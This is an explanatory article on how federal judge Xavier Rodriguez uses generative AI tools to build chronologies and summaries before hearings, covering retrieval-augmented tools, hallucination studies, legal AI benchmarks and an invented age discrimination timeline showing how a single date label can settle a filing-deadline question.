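# How Judge Xavier Rodriguez Uses AI to Prepare Hearings

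## The judge, the hearing and what was reported in April 2026

Xavier Rodriguez is a United States district judge in San Antonio, Texas, who uses generative AI to prepare for hearings. District courts are the federal trial courts. Generative AI is software built on a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to predict which words come next, which lets it write an answer to almost any request. Before a hearing, Rodriguez gives the lawyers' court papers to an AI tool, which produces a timeline of events and a summary of each side's claims.

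Wu (2026) spoke to the judge for The Washington Post and described his routine in *Judges using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings*. Rodriguez usually begins by uploading the parties' relevant court filings to the tool, which soon produces a chronology and a summary of the claims for him to review. He may then ask it for questions to put to a lawyer or for weak points in a plaintiff's argument. In areas of law he knows well, he sometimes has it draft the ruling after he has decided the outcome.

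In the most detailed hypothetical example he gave Wu, an employee has sued over age discrimination, and one side asks the judge to decide the case without a trial. Such a request can come with volumes of evidence, including transcripts of depositions, in which lawyers question witnesses under oath before trial. "I'm uploading everything," Rodriguez said. He would then tell the tool to "identify any potential statements made in this age discrimination case that appear discriminatory."

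Rodriguez gave a rough estimate of the time saved on only one task, the chronology. He said his law clerks, the lawyers who research and draft for him, "would be wasting 30, 45 minutes, an hour" on a chronology that the tool produces "instantaneously". He gave no figure for the summaries of claims, the suggested questions or the search through depositions, or for the time someone must spend checking the tool's output.

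Wu does not name the tool or report any measurement of its speed or accuracy from Rodriguez's chambers (his office and staff). The article does mention other AI products. The Los Angeles County Superior Court is trying out Learned Hand, a tool for judges from a start-up of the same name, and the federal courts have contracts for AI tools with two legal research companies. A second syndicated copy, Wu's *Judges increasingly using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings* (2026), identifies them as Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis. The only error rate Wu quotes, mistakes in 17 to 33 percent of queries, comes from a 2024 Stanford University test of those two companies' research tools, later published in a journal as *Hallucination-Free* (Magesh and Ho, 2025). The Stanford team asked the tools questions of law and did not test whether they could produce a timeline from a case file. Wu's article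 is therefore good evidence of what one judge does and how long he thinks the old way took, but not of how often the tool gets a case right.

The article was most likely first published at the very end of March 2026 or on 1 or 2 April. Althouse's blog post *My law clerks would be wasting 30, 45 minutes, an hour* (2026) quoted it under its original headline on 2 April, and the syndicated copies are dated 6 April. Wu mentions a survey of federal judges, co-authored by Rodriguez, that had appeared "this week", and Northwestern University's notice of that survey, *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026), dates from March.

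### Who the judge is

Rodriguez has sat on the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas for more than twenty years. President George W. Bush nominated him on 1 May 2003 and the Senate confirmed him on 31 July, according to *Rodriguez, Xavier* by the Federal Judicial Center, the research and education agency of the federal courts. The district court's official biography, *U.S. District Judge Xavier Rodriguez*, lists an earlier term on the Supreme Court of Texas, from September 2001 to November 2002. Before and after that term, he worked at the law firm Fulbright & Jaworski, in its litigation and its labor and employment sections.

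The Texas Board of Legal Specialization certified Rodriguez in labor and employment law in 1994. The age discrimination suit he chose as his example for the Post is therefore in the field he knows best, and he is more likely than most judges to notice a wrong or incomplete answer. A judge with a background in criminal law, for example, could give the same tool the same request and be less able to check the answer.

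St. Mary's University School of Law's *The Hon. Xavier Rodriguez* lists e-discovery and AI among his courses there. E-discovery means searching for and exchanging electronic documents in a lawsuit, and lawyers in that field used software to sort large collections of files well before the current chatbots. Rodriguez edited a textbook, *Essentials of E-Discovery*, and published two law journal articles on AI and legal practice in 2023. He chairs his court's IT committee. He also founded the Judicial AI Consortium with Magistrate Judge Maritza Braswell of Colorado and Judge Scott Schlegel of Louisiana. According to Axios' *May (A)I approach the bench?* (2026), the consortium aims to fill gaps in judges' training.

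In *Judging AI*, an article published in the journal *Judicature* the year before the Post's report, Rodriguez (2025) described experiments with AI on the record of a large voting-rights trial. He recommended the tools to other judges for producing quick timelines and summaries before scheduling conferences, and for preparing for hearings on motions to dismiss and motions for summary judgment. He was careful not to endorse any product, but he does advocate using AI this way, and he was already convinced of its usefulness when he made his remark about the hour that clerks waste.

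### What a judge needs to know before a hearing

A motion is a formal request for a ruling, and a motion hearing is the session where lawyers argue it before the judge. Fewer than 2 percent of federal civil suits reach trial, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Law Clerk Handbook* (2020), but judges decide motions in many of the others. So for many litigants, the judge's preparation for a motion matters more than anything that might have happened at a trial.

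A scheduling conference comes early in the suit. The judge meets the lawyers to narrow the issues, eliminate groundless claims and defenses, set dates for the later stages and ask whether the parties might settle. The judge needs an outline of who is suing whom and over what events, what the parties have filed so far and how much evidence they will have to exchange. The parties haven't proved anything yet, and a rough timeline may be enough for a useful conversation.

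A motion to dismiss challenges the complaint, the document the plaintiff files to start the suit. The defendant may argue that the court has no authority over the case. The more often discussed argument is that the complaint fails "to state a claim", which means that the law would offer no remedy even if every fact in it were true. The judge has to know exactly what the plaintiff alleges against each defendant and compare those allegations with what each legal claim requires. Dates can matter, since the plaintiff may have sued too late. Wording can matter too, since a summary that changes "the manager knew" to "the manager should have known" changes the question before the court.

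Summary judgment is a ruling without trial, usually made after the parties have gathered their evidence. *Rule 56. Summary Judgment*, part of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, requires the judge to grant it if the party asking shows that there is "no genuine dispute as to any material fact" and that the law entitles that party to win. A fact is material if it could affect the outcome. Suppose an employer says it dismissed a worker for poor results, and the worker points to a supervisor's remark about wanting younger staff. The judge needs to know who made the remark, how long before the dismissal, whether the speaker had any part in the decision, and which pages of the testimony show this. The testimony may run to thousands of lines, and missing one can make the difference between a ruling for the employer and a trial.

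### How clerks have prepared hearings

Law clerks have long helped judges with this reading. No statute defines their duties, and the Federal Judicial Center tells new clerks that no two judges use their clerks in exactly the same way. Before a scheduling conference, a clerk may put the documents in order and print the docket, the court's running list of what has happened in the case. When a motion comes in, the judge may ask the clerk to read it along with the responses and briefs, look for precedents the lawyers missed, write a memorandum on the facts or the law, discuss the motion and draft an order. The Center says that making sure the judge is prepared before taking the bench is one of a clerk's most important duties.

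Some judges want this help as a bench memorandum, a clerk's written briefing on the case. *The Bench Memorandum* (Klarfeld, 2011) treats it mainly as a tool of the appeals courts, though a trial judge may ask for one before a motions hearing. *The Trial Court Bench Memorandum* (Skinnion, 2019) advises clerks to find out what the judge expects before writing, because some judges read the memo early, as an introduction to the case. The memo should be impartial and critical, and not so long that the judge would be better off without it.

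Judges already used summaries written by other people to prepare for hearings, and Rodriguez has moved part of that work to a program. A clerk who has read the file can explain why an event is missing from the chronology. The Center also instructs clerks to bring the judge the arguments from all points of view, even when they hold a strong opinion. One judge quoted by the Center said of the difference between judge and clerk, "it was I who took the oath of office." The judge remains responsible for the ruling whether a clerk or a program writes the summary.

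### Hallucination, and an objection

A language model writes text that is likely given its training and the documents it is given, but likely text can be false. This fault is commonly called hallucination, which Magesh and Ho explain as the tendency to make up false information. The best-known kind is the invented precedent, which has embarrassed many lawyers.

Wu recalls two federal judges, Henry Wingate in Mississippi and Julien Neals in New Jersey, who in 2025 issued documents that cited nonexistent cases, misdescribed a plaintiff's allegations and contained false quotations. The judges attributed the errors to a clerk and an intern who had used AI. Attorneys in the cases spotted the errors, and the judges corrected the documents. For hearing preparation, the misdescribed allegations are more worrying than the false citations, because Rodriguez asks his tool for an account of what the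 parties allege. A search of a legal database would expose an invented precedent, but someone has to read the complaint to catch an invented allegation.

Two state judges in Wu's article use AI for similar tasks. Samantha Jessner of the Los Angeles County Superior Court asks the AI tool Learned Hand for the controlling California authorities on a subject. Christopher Patterson, chief judge of Florida's 14th Circuit, is doing what he calls a test run of a tool that assesses whether the law supports the parties' pleadings.

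Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, objected. He told Wu that judges settle disputes that matter a great deal to people, and that they "can't gamble with a technology that is not fully understood" and is known to hallucinate. Posner does not think the models are bad at law. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that earlier researchers had given to 31 federal judges. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. The model followed precedent and ignored sympathy, whereas sympathy had slightly influenced the human judges. In a lecture on 16 April 2026, summarized in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner described a further experiment on which jurisdiction's law should govern a dispute. The human judges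 made some mistakes and the models made none. He still has doubts, including that the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its answer.

In those experiments, the model took the role of the judge. Rodriguez gives it a smaller role, and his reply to the charge of gambling depends on that difference. "I'm doing my own preparation," he told Wu. He said he is "not strictly relying on an AI tool" and described it as "just an extra set of eyes."

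The reply is good as long as he reads the filings as closely as he would have without the tool, because an invented event in the timeline would then conflict with something he had read. It is less convincing for the chambers as a whole. If a clerk used to build the chronology and no longer does, the tool may have replaced one person's reading of the file as well as adding a check.

Rodriguez usually begins with the AI tool, although a second reader would ordinarily come after the judge. In *Judging AI*, he warned that a judge can become "anchored" to an AI answer without meaning to. Althouse raised the same concern about chronologies, suggesting that a judge's feeling for the right result may have started with something in a "supposedly neutral timeline". A timeline can have that effect even if every statement in it is true, because of the events it includes and leaves out.

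## Choosing an AI tool and uploading the court filings

An AI tool's usefulness before a hearing depends largely on which documents it can search. Some products search only the files a user uploads. Others search a database of statutes and court decisions, and a general chatbot may answer from its training alone. In *Judging AI*, Rodriguez suggested that courts consider an "à la carte" approach, using different tools for different jobs.

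### What the different tools can search

Merlin is an e-discovery product that searches only the files the user uploads. Each project needs its own secure site. Rodriguez tried it on the record of the voting-rights trial, about a thousand documents that included the testimony, the exhibits, the parties' briefs and his own earlier orders. Merlin had no legal database, so it could not check what the parties said about the law. On one disputed legal standard, its answer favored the plaintiffs, and Rodriguez suspects this was only because they had filed more briefs. He thinks Merlin may be most useful in large cases that depend on facts.

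Rodriguez thought Clearbrief might be more helpful for everyday work, including preparing for hearings. It runs inside Microsoft Word and searches uploaded documents. It can produce timelines, tables of topics and summaries of depositions. When a user copies a passage from the record into a draft, it adds a citation to the page and line. It can also access legal materials from LexisNexis and the public domain, and it scores how well a cited source supports a sentence. Rodriguez's chambers has used it to prepare timelines and to check the lawyers' briefs and the citations in his draft opinions.

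Of the tools in his article, Clearbrief is the closest match to the one in the Post's report. But as he described it in 2025, Clearbrief did not write summaries in response to a typed request, whereas the evidence search and suggested questions he described to Wu both start from one. He may now use a different product, a newer version of Clearbrief, or more than one tool.

Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis have added AI to Westlaw and Lexis, the databases American lawyers use for legal research. A user asks a legal question and gets a written answer that cites cases and statutes. CoCounsel, Thomson Reuters' AI assistant, can also work on documents the user supplies, so the same subscription may cover both legal research and work on the case file. Rodriguez says he has tested Westlaw's AI research tool and CoCounsel, but he has not published results for either.

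He has also tested Learned Hand, the product made for judges. According to CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026), it combines language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The Los Angeles County Superior Court has a contract for roughly $314,000. Its executive officer said six judges and their research attorneys use the tool mainly for research, summaries of motions and help with draft rulings. A court spokesperson said the tests cover only motions that judges have already decided, although the contract allows live cases. Riverside County has a $10,000 agreement, and attorneys there use the tool mostly for research memos. The company says it tests for accuracy and bias, but as of May 2026 it had published no results.

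General chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer from their training and from whatever the user types or uploads, sometimes with a web search. They are weakest when someone asks for legal authority and gives them nothing to search. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026), a survey of federal judges that Rodriguez co-wrote, quotes a judge whose law clerk finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write one on the same question. The AI's memo cited 11 cases, 10 of them fake. The judge did not know which tool the clerk had used, but so many invented cases suggest that it could not search a legal database.

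A legal product may run on the same model as a public chatbot. When Rodriguez tested Merlin, it used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Legal products differ from public chatbots mostly in the documents and search software that the vendor combines with the model, and in the vendor's terms for handling a court's data.

### How retrieval-augmented generation works

Merlin and the research products from Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). These tools find relevant passages in a set of documents and then have a language model write an answer from them.

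The software has to prepare a case file before anyone asks a question about it. Scanned pages are pictures, so it uses optical character recognition (OCR) to turn them into text. It then indexes the text, recording which words appear where. Many systems also convert each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. A search for remarks about age can then find "we need new blood in this department", which a search for the word "age" would miss.

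When the judge types a request, the system looks for the most relevant passages. It sends them to the language model with the request, and the model writes the answer. Merlin adds citations that link to the original documents, so a reader can click from a sentence in the summary to the testimony it is based on.

Magesh and Ho compare this to an open-book exam. A model given the relevant page can copy a date or a case name from it and is less likely to make one up.

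The search can still miss important passages, and the summary may look complete anyway. The search passes on only the passages it ranks as most relevant, and an important remark in vague language may rank too low. It can also miss a passage if the OCR software cannot read a faint photocopy or misreads a name.

The model can also misread a passage that the search finds. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* gives an example from the Stanford test, in which Lexis+ AI described a rule from a case called *Arturo D.* as good law and cited a real decision that had overruled it. With court filings, a model might mistake a lawyer's question in a deposition for the witness's answer, or report an allegation in the complaint as an established fact.

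Links help much more with misread passages than with missed ones. A clerk can open a link to check whether the tool misread the testimony, but there is no link to a passage the search failed to find. To catch a missed passage, someone has to know the file or search it another way.

### How often the legal research tools were wrong

In the 2024 Stanford test, researchers put more than 200 questions to three legal products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, and to OpenAI's GPT-4 for comparison. They checked the answers by hand and counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained false information or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. The legal products' hallucination rates were 17 to 33 percent, lower than GPT-4's.

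Lexis+ AI answered 65 percent of the questions accurately. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research answered 42 percent accurately and hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other two legal products. A Thomson Reuters executive had said that retrieval reduced hallucinations in the Westlaw product "to nearly zero". Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60 percent of the questions, for example by declining to answer or citing no source.

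Both companies told Wu that their tools had improved significantly since the study, and that the links to cases let users verify the answers. The improvement is plausible, since the study is old and did not include CoCounsel or LexisNexis's newer assistant, Protégé. But neither company took part in the newest comparable study, which the AI evaluation company Vals AI released in October 2025.

In that test, lawyers and four AI products answered 210 legal research questions. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that the AI products, including ChatGPT, were 79 to 81 percent accurate, while the lawyers, who used traditional research methods, were 71 percent accurate. ChatGPT was as accurate as the three legal products but scored 70 percent for citing reliable sources, below their average of 76 percent. The lawyers did better than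 the AI products in roughly a third of the question categories, particularly those that required reconciling conflicting authorities.

The two tests used different questions and scoring, so they do not show how much the technology improved between 2024 and 2025. The lawyers in the Vals test also got more than a quarter of the answers wrong, which gives the error rates some context. Both tests were old by late 2026. The ChatGPT model in the Vals comparison was GPT-4, which is several generations behind OpenAI's current models.

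Errors could be more or less common in a timeline than in legal research. Some of the difficulties Magesh and Ho describe, such as rules that differ between jurisdictions, matter less when a tool is only used to find events in one case file, but a missed page may matter more.

### Getting access to an approved tool

A federal judge's choice of tools depends partly on the judge's district. "There are no standards right now," Rodriguez said in Law360's *How 3 Courts Are Approaching AI Adoption*. The 94 federal judicial districts have what he called "basically 94 independent IT departments". Katherine Forrest, a retired federal judge, told Law360 that courts often lack the money for vetted tools or dedicated IT staff.

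Despite the judiciary's contracts with Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis, some judges and their staff still lacked access to approved AI tools in December 2025, when Jaitley and colleagues ran their survey. One judge wrote that the district had no approved tools yet because they were still reserved for certain judges and districts in a pilot program. Another wanted to use AI on Lexis or Westlaw, trusting them to find real cases, but wrote that this "is not yet allowed." A third was the only person in chambers with official access, which would make it hard for a clerk to run the tool or repeat a search.

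State courts differ just as widely. New Jersey built its own tool on a public language model, keeps it inside the judiciary's systems and offers training to every user. The number of users grew from 11 in early 2025 to more than 2,000. In Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, Judge Nichole Patton told Law360 that judges had not yet been cleared to use AI tools.

Rodriguez had an advantage over most judges because e-discovery vendors had let the students in his law school course use their products for ten years. When his chambers struggled to find exhibits from the voting-rights trial, he thought of asking such a company for help, and Merlin agreed. Smith's *Responsibly Diving into Generative AI with Judge Xavier Rodriguez* quotes him on court budgets in an older interview with the e-discovery company Everlaw: "We're not given a lot of money to pay for subscriptions".

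He is working toward a generative AI tool for the Western District of Texas that other federal courts could one day adopt. Law360 does not give a completion date or describe what the tool will do.

Judges can compare notes on AI through the Judicial AI Consortium, which Judge Rodriguez co-founded. The idea came from Magistrate Judge Braswell, who had been writing an online newsletter about AI. Judge Schlegel announced the launch on 23 January 2026, according to Sherman in *Judicial AI Consortium Aims to Set the Record Straight*. ABA Journal's *New group focuses on judges' use of artificial intelligence* gives 25 February as the date of the first meeting. Only judges may join, but they can come from any jurisdiction. About once a quarter, the group holds an open forum where judges can ask each other questions without vendors present.

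The consortium had about 350 members by June, when Law360 published *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026). In that article, Rodriguez called courts "woefully deficient" in vetting AI platforms for judges and in training judges to use them. The consortium can help with the training, but each district sets its own AI policy, so some members may not be free to follow the consortium's advice.

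### Deciding what to upload

Many court filings are public, so giving them to a vendor reveals little. Rodriguez used public court filings in his experiment with the voting-rights record, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts*.

Other cases involve sealed filings, which the court keeps from the public, or evidence containing private information. An age discrimination suit might include medical records or the personnel files of employees uninvolved in the dispute. Wu does not report how Rodriguez would treat sealed exhibits, but in *Judging AI* Rodriguez urged caution with confidential, privileged or otherwise sensitive material, including financial and health information.

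The judge's requests can be sensitive too. If a judge asks the tool a week before the hearing for the weaknesses in the plaintiff's argument, the request may reveal what the judge is thinking. How the vendor handles typed requests therefore matters, as well as how it handles uploaded files.

Rodriguez advises users to make sure the vendor's language model does not train on nonpublic data. A model can sometimes reproduce text from its training data, so text from a sealed document could in principle appear in an answer to someone else. Many commercial vendors promise in their contracts not to train on users' requests, but he tells users to read the terms of service before they start. If a product sends text to another company's model, the judge also needs to know what that company may do with the text.

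Security needs a separate check because hackers could steal court files even from a vendor that never trains on them. Before Rodriguez's chambers uploaded anything to Merlin, the court's IT department vetted the company's cybersecurity. A judge without such support may have to rely on a product the court already uses. One judge in the survey allows AI summaries only within Westlaw or Lexis, to keep court documents from spreading to the public.

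The files also have to be complete and readable. Rodriguez notes that many documents in the federal courts' electronic filing system have never gone through OCR, so a text search cannot find anything in them. Merlin and Clearbrief run OCR on the files they receive, but a tool that does not will be unable to read scanned exhibits. The filing system's search also leaves out documents that the parties have submitted to the court but not yet filed, so chambers must add those separately.

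A missing document can distort the result without any obvious error. If someone uploads the employer's motion but forgets the worker's response, the tool may produce a clear, well-cited account of the employer's side. An amended complaint usually replaces the original, so if both are uploaded, a summary may include claims that the plaintiff has dropped. Before asking for a timeline, a clerk can compare the uploaded files with the docket, mark the ones that later filings have replaced, and search for a phrase from one of the scanned pages.

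## Producing a chronology of the case

After Rodriguez uploads the filings, the AI tool returns a chronology, which is a dated list of the events in the case with a reference to the document that supports each one. Allison Goddard, a federal magistrate judge in the Southern District of California, also often uses AI to create timelines for her cases, according to ABA Journal. Making a chronology requires judgment about what counts as an event, which date belongs to it and whether the parties agree that it happened.

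### From the filings to a dated list

A chronology starts with finding the events. *TimelineAgent* (2026), a paper on extracting timelines from several documents, requires each event in a timeline to have happened and to have a time attached. Many dates in court filings don't mark events in the case. A brief gives the years of the old decisions it cites, and an employment contract may give dates for a bonus that the company never paid.

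The next step is to resolve vague dates. If a witness says that a manager called "two weeks later", someone has to work out two weeks after what. Zhyrko, Verberne and Han (2026) had trouble with this step in *Time as Structure*, a study of deadlines in legal documents. Their date-reading software needed to know when a document was written to complete a phrase such as "by 31 March", but the files did not supply that date. When the software used one fixed date for every file, it moved an event in a 1984 document to 2020. The researchers solved most of the problem by starting from the earliest full date in each document. They also cite work by Sun and colleagues, who found that language models order events much less accurately when a text gives relative times instead of explicit dates. A careful chronology keeps the witness's own words beside the calculated date, so that the judge can see which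 dates are estimates.

The same meeting may appear in the complaint, an email and three depositions, in different words and perhaps with different dates. The tool should merge these into one entry that cites all five documents, since one hostile meeting listed several times can look like a pattern. It should also keep separate events apart, because merging two remarks by a supervisor into one can hide a real pattern.

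Entries are easy to order once each has an exact date. An event dated only "spring 2025" has no exact place in the list, so it is better to show the range than to pick a day. Each entry also needs a record citation, which for a deposition means the page and line.

Finally, each entry needs to be marked as admitted if the other side accepts the event, disputed if the evidence conflicts, or merely alleged if a party has asserted it without offering evidence. A defendant answers the complaint paragraph by paragraph, admitting some allegations and denying others, so a tool that has both documents can compare them. These labels matter most at summary judgment, because an allegation in a complaint is not evidence.

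A court's chronology can't follow the *TimelineAgent* rule that leaves out events that did not happen. The parties may be disputing whether a supervisor made a certain remark, so the remark has to stay in the list, labeled as disputed.

The procedural history belongs in a separate list. It covers events in the lawsuit itself, such as the complaint, the motions and the judge's earlier orders. Most of it comes straight from the docket, and nobody is likely to dispute when a party filed a motion. When Rodriguez tested Merlin on the voting-rights record, he included a separate heading for procedural history in the longer prompt that he prints in *Judging AI*. Under that heading, he asked for key motions, rulings and pretrial events from the first filing to the end of the trial. He asked for the witnesses' evidence under other headings.

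Some dates don't fit clearly on either list. Before suing for age discrimination under federal law, a worker must file a charge, a formal complaint, with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). The date of the charge can decide the case, but a list built only from the court's docket may omit it because this procedural step comes before the lawsuit.

### An invented example

The following case is invented. A worker in Texas sues a former employer for age discrimination, and the employer asks for summary judgment. A good chronology of the events might look like this:

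| Date | Event | Support in the record | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 17 February 2025 | Supervisor says the department needs "new blood" | Worker's deposition, page 41, lines 7–12 ("two weeks before they told me") | Disputed |
| 3 March 2025 | Manager tells the worker that the job will end | Letter, Exhibit 4 | Admitted |
| 28 March 2025 | Worker's last day at work | Payroll record, Exhibit 9 | Admitted |
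| April 2025 | A younger colleague takes over the worker's duties | Complaint, paragraph 22 | Alleged |
| 9 January 2026 | Worker files a charge with the EEOC | Charge, Exhibit 12 | Admitted |

The federal Age Discrimination in Employment Act gives a worker 180 days to file the charge, or 300 days in states such as Texas that have their own age discrimination law and an agency to enforce it. The worker filed this charge 312 days after hearing the news on 3 March 2025 and 287 days after the last day at work, 28 March, so it was on time only if the count starts from the last day at work.

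The Supreme Court considered a similar gap in *Delaware State College v. Ricks* (1980), where a college denied a professor tenure but let him work for about another year. The Court held that the filing period began when the college made its decision and told him, not when the job ended. Ricks's claim concerned national origin, but courts apply the same rule to age claims. The charge in the invented case is therefore late, unless the worker can show that the letter of 3 March left the decision open or that an exception pauses the filing period.

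The tool might instead replace the two March entries with one, "Termination, 28 March 2025", and cite the payroll record. A judge who counts from that date reaches day 287 and sees no problem. If the tool writes "Termination, 3 March 2025" and cites the letter, the same judge reaches day 312. Both entries give a correct date and cite a real document, but the word "termination" doesn't show the judge that there were two events and that the count depends on which one the law uses.

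The answer to that question depends on the applicable law as well as the documents. In Britain, the time limit for an unfair dismissal claim runs from the "effective date of termination", which for this worker would normally be 28 March. In a small trial, a legal professional checked the tool made by Zhyrko and colleagues on three Dutch and EU immigration documents and found almost the same mistake. The tool had counted a deadline from the date of a decision, although under the statute it runs from the date of notification, and the output did not state this assumption.

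The researchers designed their system to stop and show the candidates when it finds several possible starting dates. A judge can do something similar with an ordinary tool by asking it to list every date connected with the end of the job and label each one plainly, such as "told", "last worked" or "last paid". The judge then decides which date the time limit runs from.

### How errors show

A wrong date is the easiest error to catch. If the scanning software misreads a faint "3 March" as "8 March", anyone who clicks on the citation sees the real date on the letter. Checking a date that the tool calculated takes a little longer, because the reader has to find the witness's words and redo the calculation.

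A reader can often spot an allegation stated as fact by checking the citation. If the chronology says outright that a younger colleague took over the worker's duties, but the citation leads to the complaint, the entry should be labeled an allegation. Disputed testimony is harder to spot. Clicking the citation for the "new blood" entry confirms that the worker described the remark under oath, but the supervisor's denial is in another deposition, so the reader will learn of the dispute only if the entry cites both. In one of the runs by Zhyrko and colleagues, the software used a dismissal date that the worker had argued for but the tribunal had rejected.

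Comparing an entry with its cited page usually reveals when the chronology has merged two events, because the details don't match. For example, if the chronology places the "new blood" remark at the 3 March meeting, the deposition page will show that it was made two weeks earlier. The check misses the error when the cited page fully matches one of the two events. An entry reading "Termination, 28 March 2025" would pass because the payroll record gives 28 March as the last day.

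Checking the citations won't reveal an event that the chronology left out, because that event has no entry. In the Dutch and EU trial, all 18 entries that the reviewer checked were correct, but six legally relevant dates were missing, and the tool's own check for gaps caught only two of them. The ones it missed included dates that gave only a month and year, a second event on a day already in the list, and a date with a Dutch month name. With only one reviewer and three documents, the trial can't establish an error rate.

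To find omissions, a clerk has to start from the documents and check whether the chronology covers them. The clerk can list the uploaded files that no entry cites and open the ones that look important. The clerk can also compare the chronology with each side's account of the facts in its brief, since each party has a reason to mention the events that help it. A narrower request, such as one for every event between 1 February and 31 March, may also turn up events that the first request missed.

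The parties are well placed to notice what is missing. The American Arbitration Association, which runs private proceedings to settle disputes outside court, has built this check into its AI Arbitrator. *All rise for JudgeGPT* (Feiner, 2026) describes how the system makes a timeline from both sides' filings and then prompts each side to report any errors or omissions. A human arbitrator reads the timeline with the parties' comments. The system handles only construction disputes that the arbitrator can decide from documents alone, and both sides must agree to use it.

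A judge's chronology normally stays in chambers, so the lawyers can't correct it. But the judge could read the main dates aloud at the start of a hearing and ask whether both sides accept them. This would take a few minutes and would probably reveal that the letter of 3 March had been left out, because the employer's lawyer would want it included.

### How accurate the tools are

In a study published in February 2025, Vals AI compared three legal AI products with lawyers on this task. Law firms supplied ten requests for a chronology, each based on a single document, along with model answers. The model answers were broken into 118 checks, each for a date or an important fact. The lawyers and Harvey Assistant each passed 80.2 percent of the checks. Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel passed 78.0 percent, and Oliver, from the start-up Vecflow, passed 66.9 percent.

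CoCounsel and the lawyers differed by two or three checks out of 118, too few to show that either was better. The best tool and the lawyers each missed about a fifth of what the law firms expected. Some of these misses were small, because an answer could lose marks for giving too little detail about an event it included. The scores are less informative about invented events, because they measured whether expected items were present and did not count false additions.

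One of the ten requests concerned a decision by the National Labor Relations Board, a federal agency that handles disputes between employers and workers. The decision was only five pages long and the model answer had ten events, but the average score was 78.2 percent. Only CoCounsel found all ten events. The three chronologies with the longest source documents were among the four with the lowest scores.

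A summary judgment file is harder still, because the events are spread over many documents. Vals AI acknowledges that its task was much simpler than preparing a chronology for a contested case. A question from another part of the study, which asked for 40 pieces of information from three credit agreements, gives some idea of the difference. CoCounsel found 61.7 percent of them, the lawyers 39.2 percent, Harvey Assistant 36.7 percent and Oliver 11.7 percent. The exact figures mean little for a judge because they come from one question about loans, but the lawyers also missed most of the items, so a clerk's chronology of a large file is not a perfect standard for judging a tool.

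The study has other limitations. A language model graded the answers. Vendors could withdraw a product from any task before publication, and vLex withdrew its product from the chronology task. Vals AI also had a customer relationship with at least one participant. The lawyers came from an outside legal services company and, unlike a law clerk, did not know the cases or the judge. The products have changed since the study, and Vals AI's follow-up in October 2025 tested legal research, not chronologies.

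Newer tests cover separate steps in producing a chronology. *LexKairos* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on Chinese cases and statutes. In 500 of the questions, the models had to put four events from a case in order. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered 98.4 percent of these correctly. Google's Gemini 3 Flash answered 90.0 percent correctly, and 98.2 percent in its "thinking" mode, in which it works through a problem before answering.

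The scores were lower when the models had to find events themselves. Some of these questions asked for the event nearest to a given one, and others for every event in a given period. In thinking mode, GPT-5.4 scored 86.2 percent and Gemini 3 Flash 88.7 percent. In the same mode, both models did worst on case facts when they had to apply a time limit to decide whether a legal right had lapsed or the time to sue had run out, scoring between 69 and 75.

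The ordering result is reassuring, but probably better than a judge would get with a real case file. Li and colleagues used only events that had exact dates and were at least one day apart. They took them from court decisions, in which a judge had already organised the facts, unlike in a file of depositions and emails. *LexChronos* (2026), which describes a system for extracting timelines from Indian Supreme Court judgments, has a similar limit because its test set consisted of 2,000 synthetic judgments.

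The test by Zhyrko and colleagues is the closest to the invented example. They took six judgments of the UK Employment Appeal Tribunal, containing seven rulings on whether a worker had claimed in time. They removed the sentences that gave away the answer and put the cases to several models. GPT-5.4's answers matched the tribunal's rulings on three of the seven. In two of its answers, GPT-5.4 calculated that the claim was late but concluded that it was in time. The same contradiction appeared in six of 21 answers from GPT-5.4 and its two smaller versions, each time treating a late claim as in time.

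The researchers then split the task, using a model to find the dates and ordinary software to apply the time limit. When people supplied the correct facts, the software reproduced six of the seven rulings. For a larger test, the researchers changed the dates in the same cases to make 427 variations and used a small open model, Gemma, to find the dates. On the variations that both methods answered, the combined system was right 90.2 percent of the time, against 61.2 percent for Gemma alone. But the combined system gave no answer for a third of the variations. If those count as errors, it was slightly worse than Gemma alone, at 60.4 percent against 64.6 percent.

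All 427 variations come from seven rulings under British law, so the percentages may not carry over to Texas, but the kind of mistake probably will. When the system went wrong, it had usually misidentified the event that started the time period. In a separate test on contracts, a model counted 21 days from the date of a letter when the clause required counting from the day the agreement took effect. A judge can avoid the arithmetic errors by using a date calculator, but someone who knows the rule still has to choose the starting event.

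### Whether a timeline is a lower-risk use

Daniel Ho, who co-wrote the Stanford test of legal research tools, and Helena Lyng-Olsen, a former research fellow at Stanford's RegLab, reviewed how courts use AI. Feiner reports that they count organising a timeline of key events and searching text and video exhibits among the lower-risk uses. The higher-risk uses they list include translation, transcription, legal analysis and predicting the outcome of a case.

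This ranking is reasonable, partly because a judge can check a date against a document in seconds, while checking a legal argument may take hours. The lawyers also provide some protection against errors. In the invented case, the employer's lawyer has good reason to argue that the charge was late and to put the letter of 3 March at the front of the motion. A judge who reads the motion will see that the letter conflicts with the chronology's entry "Termination, 28 March 2025". Rodriguez, a specialist in employment law, would probably ask when the worker received notice even if the chronology left that out.

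The invented case also shows that the ranking can fail, because labeling one of two dates "termination" implies a position on when the 300 days began. That is legal analysis, which Ho and Lyng-Olsen put in the higher-risk group. The judge asked only for a timeline and may not notice that it also contains an answer to a legal question.

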